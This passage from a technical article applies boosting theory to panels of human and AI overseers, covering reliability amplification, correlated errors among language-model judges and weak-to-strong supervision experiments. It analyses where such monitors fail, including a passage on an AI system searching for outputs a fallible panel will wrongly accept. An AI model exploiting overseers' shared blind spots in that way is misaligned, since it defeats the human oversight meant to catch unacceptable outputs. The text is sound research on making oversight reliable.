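However, each call needs more data and time, because one example of the XOR takes k examples of f and its input is k times as long. If the weak learner runs in polynomial time, the running time of a call grows by a factor that is a power of log(1/γ). The booster needs about k²·log(1/δ)/γ² additional examples, so it still uses about as many examples as other boosters.

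The class of functions must be **closed under k-XOR**, meaning that whenever it contains f, it also contains the XOR of k copies of f on separate inputs. The class in Freund's lower bound is not closed, because it has only one random function for each input length. Small circuits of constant depth are closed if γ is at least 1/n^c for some constant c, because k is then of order log n and such circuits can compute the XOR of that many bits.

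A second version works on the uniform distribution and calls the weak learner only once. The weak learner has to succeed only on that distribution, but the class must be closed under the XOR of order log(1/γ)/δ copies of a function. A similar booster by Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton in 1993 required closure for order 1/(γ²δ) copies. Neither booster conflicts with Kearns and Valiant's result about monotone functions, because the XOR of two copies of a monotone function is generally not monotone.

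Making fewer calls doesn't make the final predictor smaller. The decoder may have to try on the order of k/γ² random tuples before it accepts an output, so one prediction can run the weak hypothesis that many times. A circuit for the final predictor would have to contain all these runs, so its size would still include the factor 1/γ².

The constants are also large. If a predictor gets the whole tuple right with probability p, Prairie and Tan's decoding theorem requires tuples of at least 512·log(2/p)/δ inputs. Even for p = 0.05 and an error of δ = 1%, this is almost 190,000 inputs, so the bounds give little information about practical values of γ.

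Restricting the weak learner's hypotheses is another way to avoid Freund's bound. Prairie and Tan cite a booster by Noga Alon and colleagues that reaches 99% accuracy with order 1/γ calls to the weak learner if the hypotheses come from a class of constant VC dimension. Its running time is exponential in 1/γ.

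## Applying the result to a panel of weak overseers

An **overseer** is a person or model that judges whether an AI system's output is acceptable. Several overseers might be reliable together even if none is reliable alone, and boosting seems to offer a way to combine them. To apply it, we treat each output under review as an input x, the correct verdict as f(x) and each overseer as a predictor. The boosting guarantee covers the panel only under certain conditions, which many real panels don't meet.

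### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a related problem in October 2016. He wanted to build a capable system out of many weaker agents, but each agent adds another chance of failure. If each of ten agents fails 1% of the time and the result depends on all ten, it is bad 9.6% of the time. **Reliability amplification** turns a policy that fails with probability ε into one of similar ability that fails much less often.

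Christiano's scheme draws three agents independently. They talk, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If each agent is bad with probability ε, at least two of the three are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is about 0.03% for ε = 1%. The scheme has no defence in that case.

The same polynomial bounds the error of Schapire's three-hypothesis vote. Christiano assumes that the agents fail independently, while Schapire reweights the inputs to make the hypotheses differ.

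It is much more likely, with probability about 3ε, that exactly one agent is bad. Choosing at random among the three proposals would then fail a third of the time, which brings the overall failure rate back to about ε. Christiano hoped that good agents could recognise good proposals at least slightly better than chance, and that repeating the procedure would turn this slight advantage into a large one. Boosting likewise depends on repetition to amplify a slight advantage. Suppose this recognition lowers the chance of picking the bad proposal from ⅓ to ¼. One use of the scheme then multiplies the failure rate by about ¾. Ten nested uses reduce a 1% failure rate to about 0.06% if the advantage stays the same each time, but they require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 agents.

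Christiano's problem differs from boosting in what counts as a failure. He defines a good agent as one that behaves well on every input and a bad agent as one that may behave badly on any input, whereas boosting deals with predictors that are right on some inputs and wrong on others. If most agents fail on the same few inputs, voting raises the failure rate on those inputs. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification, and proposed measuring progress by how hard it is to find a bad input.

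He also noted that the agents must be able to agree. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks an answer at random. If agents with different good answers cannot agree on one of them, the failure rate stays at 1% no matter how many agents take part. Yes/no verdicts avoid this problem because only one of the two is right.

### What boosting requires of overseers

A booster needs the correct verdict on every training case to set the weights. These verdicts might come from later outcomes, faults the organisers planted, or slow expert review. But if some are wrong at random, a booster like Kalai and Servedio's can still bring the error close to the noise rate.

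Systematic errors in the training verdicts are worse. If the organisers use the panel's own majority as the correct verdict, the panel is right on every training case by definition, so the booster has nothing to correct. Any overseer who disagrees with a mistaken majority counts as wrong.

For a smooth booster, the weak-learning condition must hold for every weighting of the cases with density at least δ, which is a much stronger requirement than good average accuracy. For example, an overseer who is always right on 20% of the cases and guesses on the rest has an average accuracy of 60%, but no advantage over chance on the other 80%.

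No fallible overseer can meet this condition alone when δ is small. For example, an overseer who is wrong on 40% of the cases has zero accuracy on those cases. The condition therefore applies to the pool as a whole. For every dense enough weighting, some overseer in the pool must be right on at least ½ + γ of the weight. By the min-max argument that Holenstein used, some vote among the members of such a pool is accurate, and boosting is a way to find it.

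Luck can make a pool of overseers look better than it is. If 101 overseers all guess on 100 hard training cases, the luckiest will typically be right on 62 or 63. A booster would count this as an advantage of 12 or 13 percentage points over chance and give that overseer extra votes, although the advantage disappears on new cases. With 10,000 hard training cases, the luckiest overseer would be right on only about 51.3% of them.

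If no overseer in the current pool has an advantage on some weighting, the booster needs a new overseer who has one. Learning theory assumes that the weak learner supplies one. With people or language models, the organisers would have to recruit someone with the missing knowledge or train a new overseer on the cases that the earlier ones misjudged. Such training may work well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

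Finally, new cases must come from the same distribution as the training cases. A weighted vote over 101 fixed overseers has VC dimension at most 101, so reaching an error of 10% on new cases requires on the order of 1,000 training cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. If some kinds of case are up to r times as common in deployment as in training, the error can be up to r times as large. With r = 10, a panel's error could rise from 1% to 10%.

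An AI system that searches for outputs the panel will accept can change the distribution far more than that. If the panel wrongly accepts each unacceptable output with probability 1%, independently of the others, a system that tries 100 of them will get at least one accepted with probability 63%. Noarov and Roth's online booster works even when an adversary chooses the cases, but it needs the correct verdict after each one.

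Organisers who take a majority vote of a fixed panel cannot recruit or train anyone. They also don't use the correct verdicts, even if they have them, so an expert's vote counts the same as a guesser's. Nor do they check whether any panel member has an advantage on the cases the vote gets wrong. The method instead assumes that most of the panel is right on nearly every case.

### Three panels with the same average accuracy

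Average accuracy says little about whether that assumption holds. Consider three panels of 101 overseers. Every overseer is right 60% of the time on average, and given the case, the overseers' errors are independent. Only the spread of accuracy across cases differs:

- In the **even panel**, all cases are alike, and each overseer is right on each of them with probability 60%.
- In the **guessing panel**, accuracy is 50% on a fifth of the cases and 62.5% on the rest.
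- In the **misled panel**, accuracy is 40% on a fifth of the cases and 65% on the rest.

| Panel | Majority on the hard fifth | Majority on the rest | Majority overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Guessing | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Misled | 2% | 99.9% | 80% |

The majority is right on a case if at least 51 overseers are. In the even panel, 60.6 overseers are right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the majority fails about 2% of the time. The guessing panel's majority fails less often on the easier cases, but the panel has no information about the hard fifth. In the misled panel, each overseer leans only slightly towards the wrong verdict on the hard cases, but the majority is almost certain to be wrong on them.

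Adding overseers makes only the even panel more accurate. With 1,001 members, its majority vote is almost always right, while the guessing panel's is still right 90% of the time and the misled panel's 80%.

The guessing panel's hard fifth is a hard-core set, since no overseer has an expected advantage on it. Its density is 20%, about twice the error of the vote. The misled panel has a hard-core measure that gives full weight to the hard fifth and weight 1/6 to every other case. Its density is ⅓, and each overseer is right on exactly half of the weight. If we ran IHA on enough cases with either panel as the pool and δ below the density of that panel's hard-core measure, the run would get stuck.

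### What boosting could add

Suppose first that the organisers of the guessing panel can find specialists who are right 60% of the time on the hard fifth and guess on everything else. Their average accuracy is only 52%, so they look like poor overseers. The booster still selects them, because by then most of the weight is on the hard cases. After 100 specialists have joined, a plain majority of the 201 votes is right on about 92% of the hard cases and 96% of the others. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to about 96%. With ten times as many original members and specialists, it would exceed 99.99%.

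The misled panel needs more specialists, because the first hundred only cancel the original members' votes on the hard fifth, leaving the majority right about half the time there. With 200 specialists, overall accuracy rises from 80% to about 94.5%.

The specialists' guesses on the other cases reduce overall accuracy somewhat. Sending the hard cases to 101 specialists and the rest to the original guessing panel would raise it to about 99%, but that requires recognising the hard cases in advance. The booster's weights don't provide a way to do this, because a hard-core measure depends on the correct verdicts.

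Recognising the hard cases would also help the misled panel without any new overseers. On those cases, the reverse of each member's verdict is right 60% of the time, so reversing the panel's vote there would raise its overall accuracy to about 99.5%. A much larger panel could partly recognise the hard cases from the vote count, because the majority gets about 60% of the votes on them and 65% on the others. With 101 votes, the majority's share varies by chance by nearly five percentage points, which hides the difference.

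Boosting can improve both panels, but only if it adds overseers who know something about the hard cases or uses a combining rule that can distinguish between the cases. Reweighting the original members' votes doesn't help, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Correlated errors among language models

Whether AI overseers resemble the even panel or the misled one is an empirical question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It compared each pair among 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and each pair among 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford.

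On HELM, the pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were an extreme case. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A panel with both models would in effect count one overseer twice.

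Choosing models from different companies and with different architectures removes only a small part of the agreement between their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Hugging Face data, sharing a company adds 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing an architecture adds 7.6. Two models of average accuracy that share neither still give the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both get wrong. Agreement also rises with accuracy. On HELM, the predicted rate is 60% for two average models and about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

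The same study also examines one model judging another. The judge answers the question itself and accepts the other model's answer if the two match. When both are wrong, an average pair on HELM gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so the judge's verdict is right only 40% of the time, the same rate as on the misled panel's hard fifth. When only the judge is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models and underestimated that of stronger ones.

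*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested judges in a way closer to ordinary oversight. Nine models judged, without a reference answer, whether 39 other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions were right. The paper measured each judge's similarity to each model using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%.

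For yes/no verdicts, Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, applied to the models' final answers, reduces to an older one called **error consistency**. Let c be the fraction of cases on which two overseers are either both right or both wrong, and let e be the fraction expected if their errors were independent across cases. The measure is

(c − e)/(1 − e).

It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 when the two overseers err on exactly the same cases.

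The three panels show how easily this measure can miss a serious problem. Two overseers with 60% accuracy and unrelated errors are both right or both wrong on 52% of cases. This rises to 52.5% in the guessing panel and 54% in the misled panel, so their error consistencies are only 0.01 and 0.04. Detecting even the 0.04 in a single pair takes about 2,500 cases if we require a difference of two standard errors. Yet that much similarity between pairs is enough to limit a large panel to 80% accuracy. Similarity scores near zero for every pair are therefore weak evidence that a majority vote will work.

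Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and the models they tested are now well behind the frontier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, reports a similar pattern in a single field. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

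On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. This doesn't show that a better combining rule could recover nearly all the answers, because having one correct member on each case is much weaker than the weak-learning condition. In a panel of three where exactly one member is right on each case, the majority is always wrong. If each member is right on a different third of the cases, no member is right on more than a third.

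A weighted vote could still outperform the majority vote on the Colombian benchmark. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions and the best model on 9.5%, so the best model was right on at least 39% of the questions that the majority missed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that no unsupervised rule recovers the correct answers that individual models give. This does not rule out boosting, because a booster sets its weights using questions with known answers.

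### Experiments with boosted supervisors

Researchers have also tried to boost weak supervisors directly. Most of this work follows a 2023 set-up by Burns and colleagues, in which a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produces. The weak model stands in for human supervisors and the strong one for a future system that knows more than they do. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) replaced the single supervisor with a series of weak models, using AdaBoost and gradient boosting to focus each new one on the earlier ones' errors.

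Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, extended the idea from yes/no labels to generated text. They divided questions into easy ones, for which the weak models see the true answers, and hard ones, for which they don't. The procedure treats every token (a word or part of a word) of an answer as a separate training case:

1. Give every token in the easy answers the same weight.
2. Train a new weak model on a sample drawn according to the weights.
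3. Compute the model's weighted error. If it is no lower than the error of the original pre-trained model, stop.
4. Give the model a vote that is larger the lower its error, raise the weights of the tokens it got wrong, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, or when step 3 stops the loop, add up the models' predicted probabilities in proportion to their votes, use the result to answer the hard questions, and train the strong model on those answers.

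This design meets two of boosting's conditions, since it has correct verdicts for training and creates new overseers from past failures. It drops the condition that new cases resemble the training cases in order to test whether supervision on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

Its weak-learning condition also differs from the usual one. If ε is the weighted error of the new model and ε₀ the error of the pre-trained model, the vote is

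ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(ε₀/(1 − ε₀)),

which is positive exactly when ε is below ε₀. For ε₀ = ½ the second term is zero, and the condition is the same as AdaBoost's. Language models choose among thousands of tokens, so ε₀ can be well above ½, and the procedure then accepts models that are usually wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues derive a training-error bound that falls exponentially as long as the condition holds. Whatever that bound covers, the condition alone doesn't guarantee a correct combined answer. Suppose ε₀ is 70% and every new model, independently on each token, has a 35% chance of picking the correct continuation and a 65% chance of picking one particular wrong continuation. Each model meets the condition in every round, but the combined probabilities still favour the wrong continuation on almost every token. Multiclass boosting has the same problem with weak learners that only beat random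 guessing.

In the experiments, the combined weak models improved by up to 4% on test questions like the training ones. On harder questions, they improved by up to 4.3% within the same dataset and up to 6% on a different dataset. The strong models trained on their answers improved by up to 3.2%, 2.4% and 2.3% respectively. Training new supervisors on past failures helped, even on questions unlike those in training. The theorem assumes that the weak models keep an advantage on every weighting a booster could produce, and these gains do not show that they did.

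Goel and colleagues studied the role of model diversity in the same set-up. They trained strong models on the labels of weak ones for 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets, 180 runs in all. The strong model gained more on tasks where its predictions differed more from the supervisor's. This fits their view that the two models contribute different knowledge. However, each strong model had only one supervisor in each run, so the experiment did not test a vote among several judges.

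### What follows from the theorem and what is analogy

The theorem applies exactly to a finite list of cases with known correct verdicts. Once we have recorded every overseer's verdict on every case, either some weighted vote of the overseers is accurate, or there is a dense weighting of the cases on which every overseer does little better than guessing. The proof holds whether the predictors are circuits, language models or people, and their errors need not be independent.

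The theorem applies to the verdicts actually recorded, so it holds even if a person might give a different verdict on another day. Predicting that person's future verdicts is a statistical question and requires a large enough sample, as the example of the lucky guessers shows.

The hard-core lemma itself carries over less directly, because it is about circuits of limited size. Human and AI overseers have no agreed measure of effort that adds up as gates do, and nobody has proved that all overseers below some level of effort must fail. Cases on which a panel does badly are hard for its members as they currently work, but the same members might do well with more time, better tools or a chance to consult one another, just as a larger circuit may do well on a hard-core set.

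The theorem also doesn't cover discussion among the overseers. In Christiano's scheme the agents talk before they vote, and one agent's good argument may change the others' verdicts. A booster only combines verdicts that the overseers have already given. Discussion could therefore succeed where every weighted vote fails, but it could also spread one persuasive agent's mistake to the rest. Christiano assumed that the agents have roughly equal abilities, because a much more capable bad agent could mislead the good ones in ways they cannot detect.

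Training new overseers on past failures resembles a call to the weak learner, but how closely depends on the training. If a language model judges the earlier failures correctly because it has memorised them, its advantage on those failures won't carry over to new cases. Similarly, the bounds on rounds and on parallel calls limit what a booster can guarantee without any information about its weak learner, but real overseers may have useful properties that those worst cases exclude.

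### The case for specialised overseers

The members of the misled panel all have the same blind spot. A panel whose members know different things can do much better at the same average accuracy. Suppose cases fall into five equally common fields, such as medicine, law or computer security. Each of 101 overseers is right 90% of the time in one field and 52.5% of the time in the other four, which averages to 60%. If a fifth of the panel specialises in each field, the majority is right about 98% of the time, as it is in the even panel.

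This panel also meets the condition for boosting. The overseers' average accuracy is 60% on every case, so it is 60% under any weighting of the cases. At least one overseer must therefore be right on at least 60% of the weight. The overseers' individual weaknesses don't prevent this because they fall on different cases.

Boosting becomes useful when some specialists are scarce. Suppose only five of the 101 overseers understand security, which makes up a fifth of the cases. These five are right on 90% of security cases and guess on the rest, while the other 96 guess on security cases and are right on 62.5% of the rest. A plain majority vote is right on about 66% of security cases and 93% of all cases. Giving each security specialist three votes raises these figures to about 87% and 96%. The pool meets the weak-learning condition because, on any mix of the two kinds of case, either the specialists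 or the others beat guessing by at least 9.5 percentage points.

Real organisations have good reasons to expect something like this, because they already assign doctors, lawyers and security engineers to different questions, and a person who misses a fault in one field may reliably notice it in another. They can also recruit in response to failures. If a boosting run on past cases with known verdicts gets stuck, it produces a weighted list of cases on which nobody in the pool has a sufficient advantage, and that list shows what knowledge the next overseer needs.

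Language models are less obviously diverse, because they often learn from much the same text. Different instructions or a different provider may change how a model judges without changing the information it draws on. Kim and colleagues' regression suggests that choosing among providers and architectures leaves most of the shared error in place. More accurate models also tend to agree, which is a reason not to simply choose the best ones. Models with access to different evidence may be a better source of diversity. One might run the code under review while another checks its citations and a third reads the logs of what the AI system did, and each could detect faults that the others cannot.

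Organisers can test a particular pool directly. They set aside some of the cases with known verdicts, run a smooth booster on the rest with the existing overseers as its weak learner, and check the resulting vote on the held-out cases. If the run gets stuck, they can add an overseer with different knowledge or evidence and continue. The test depends on the quality of the cases with known verdicts, and no such cases exist for AI outputs that nobody can yet evaluate.
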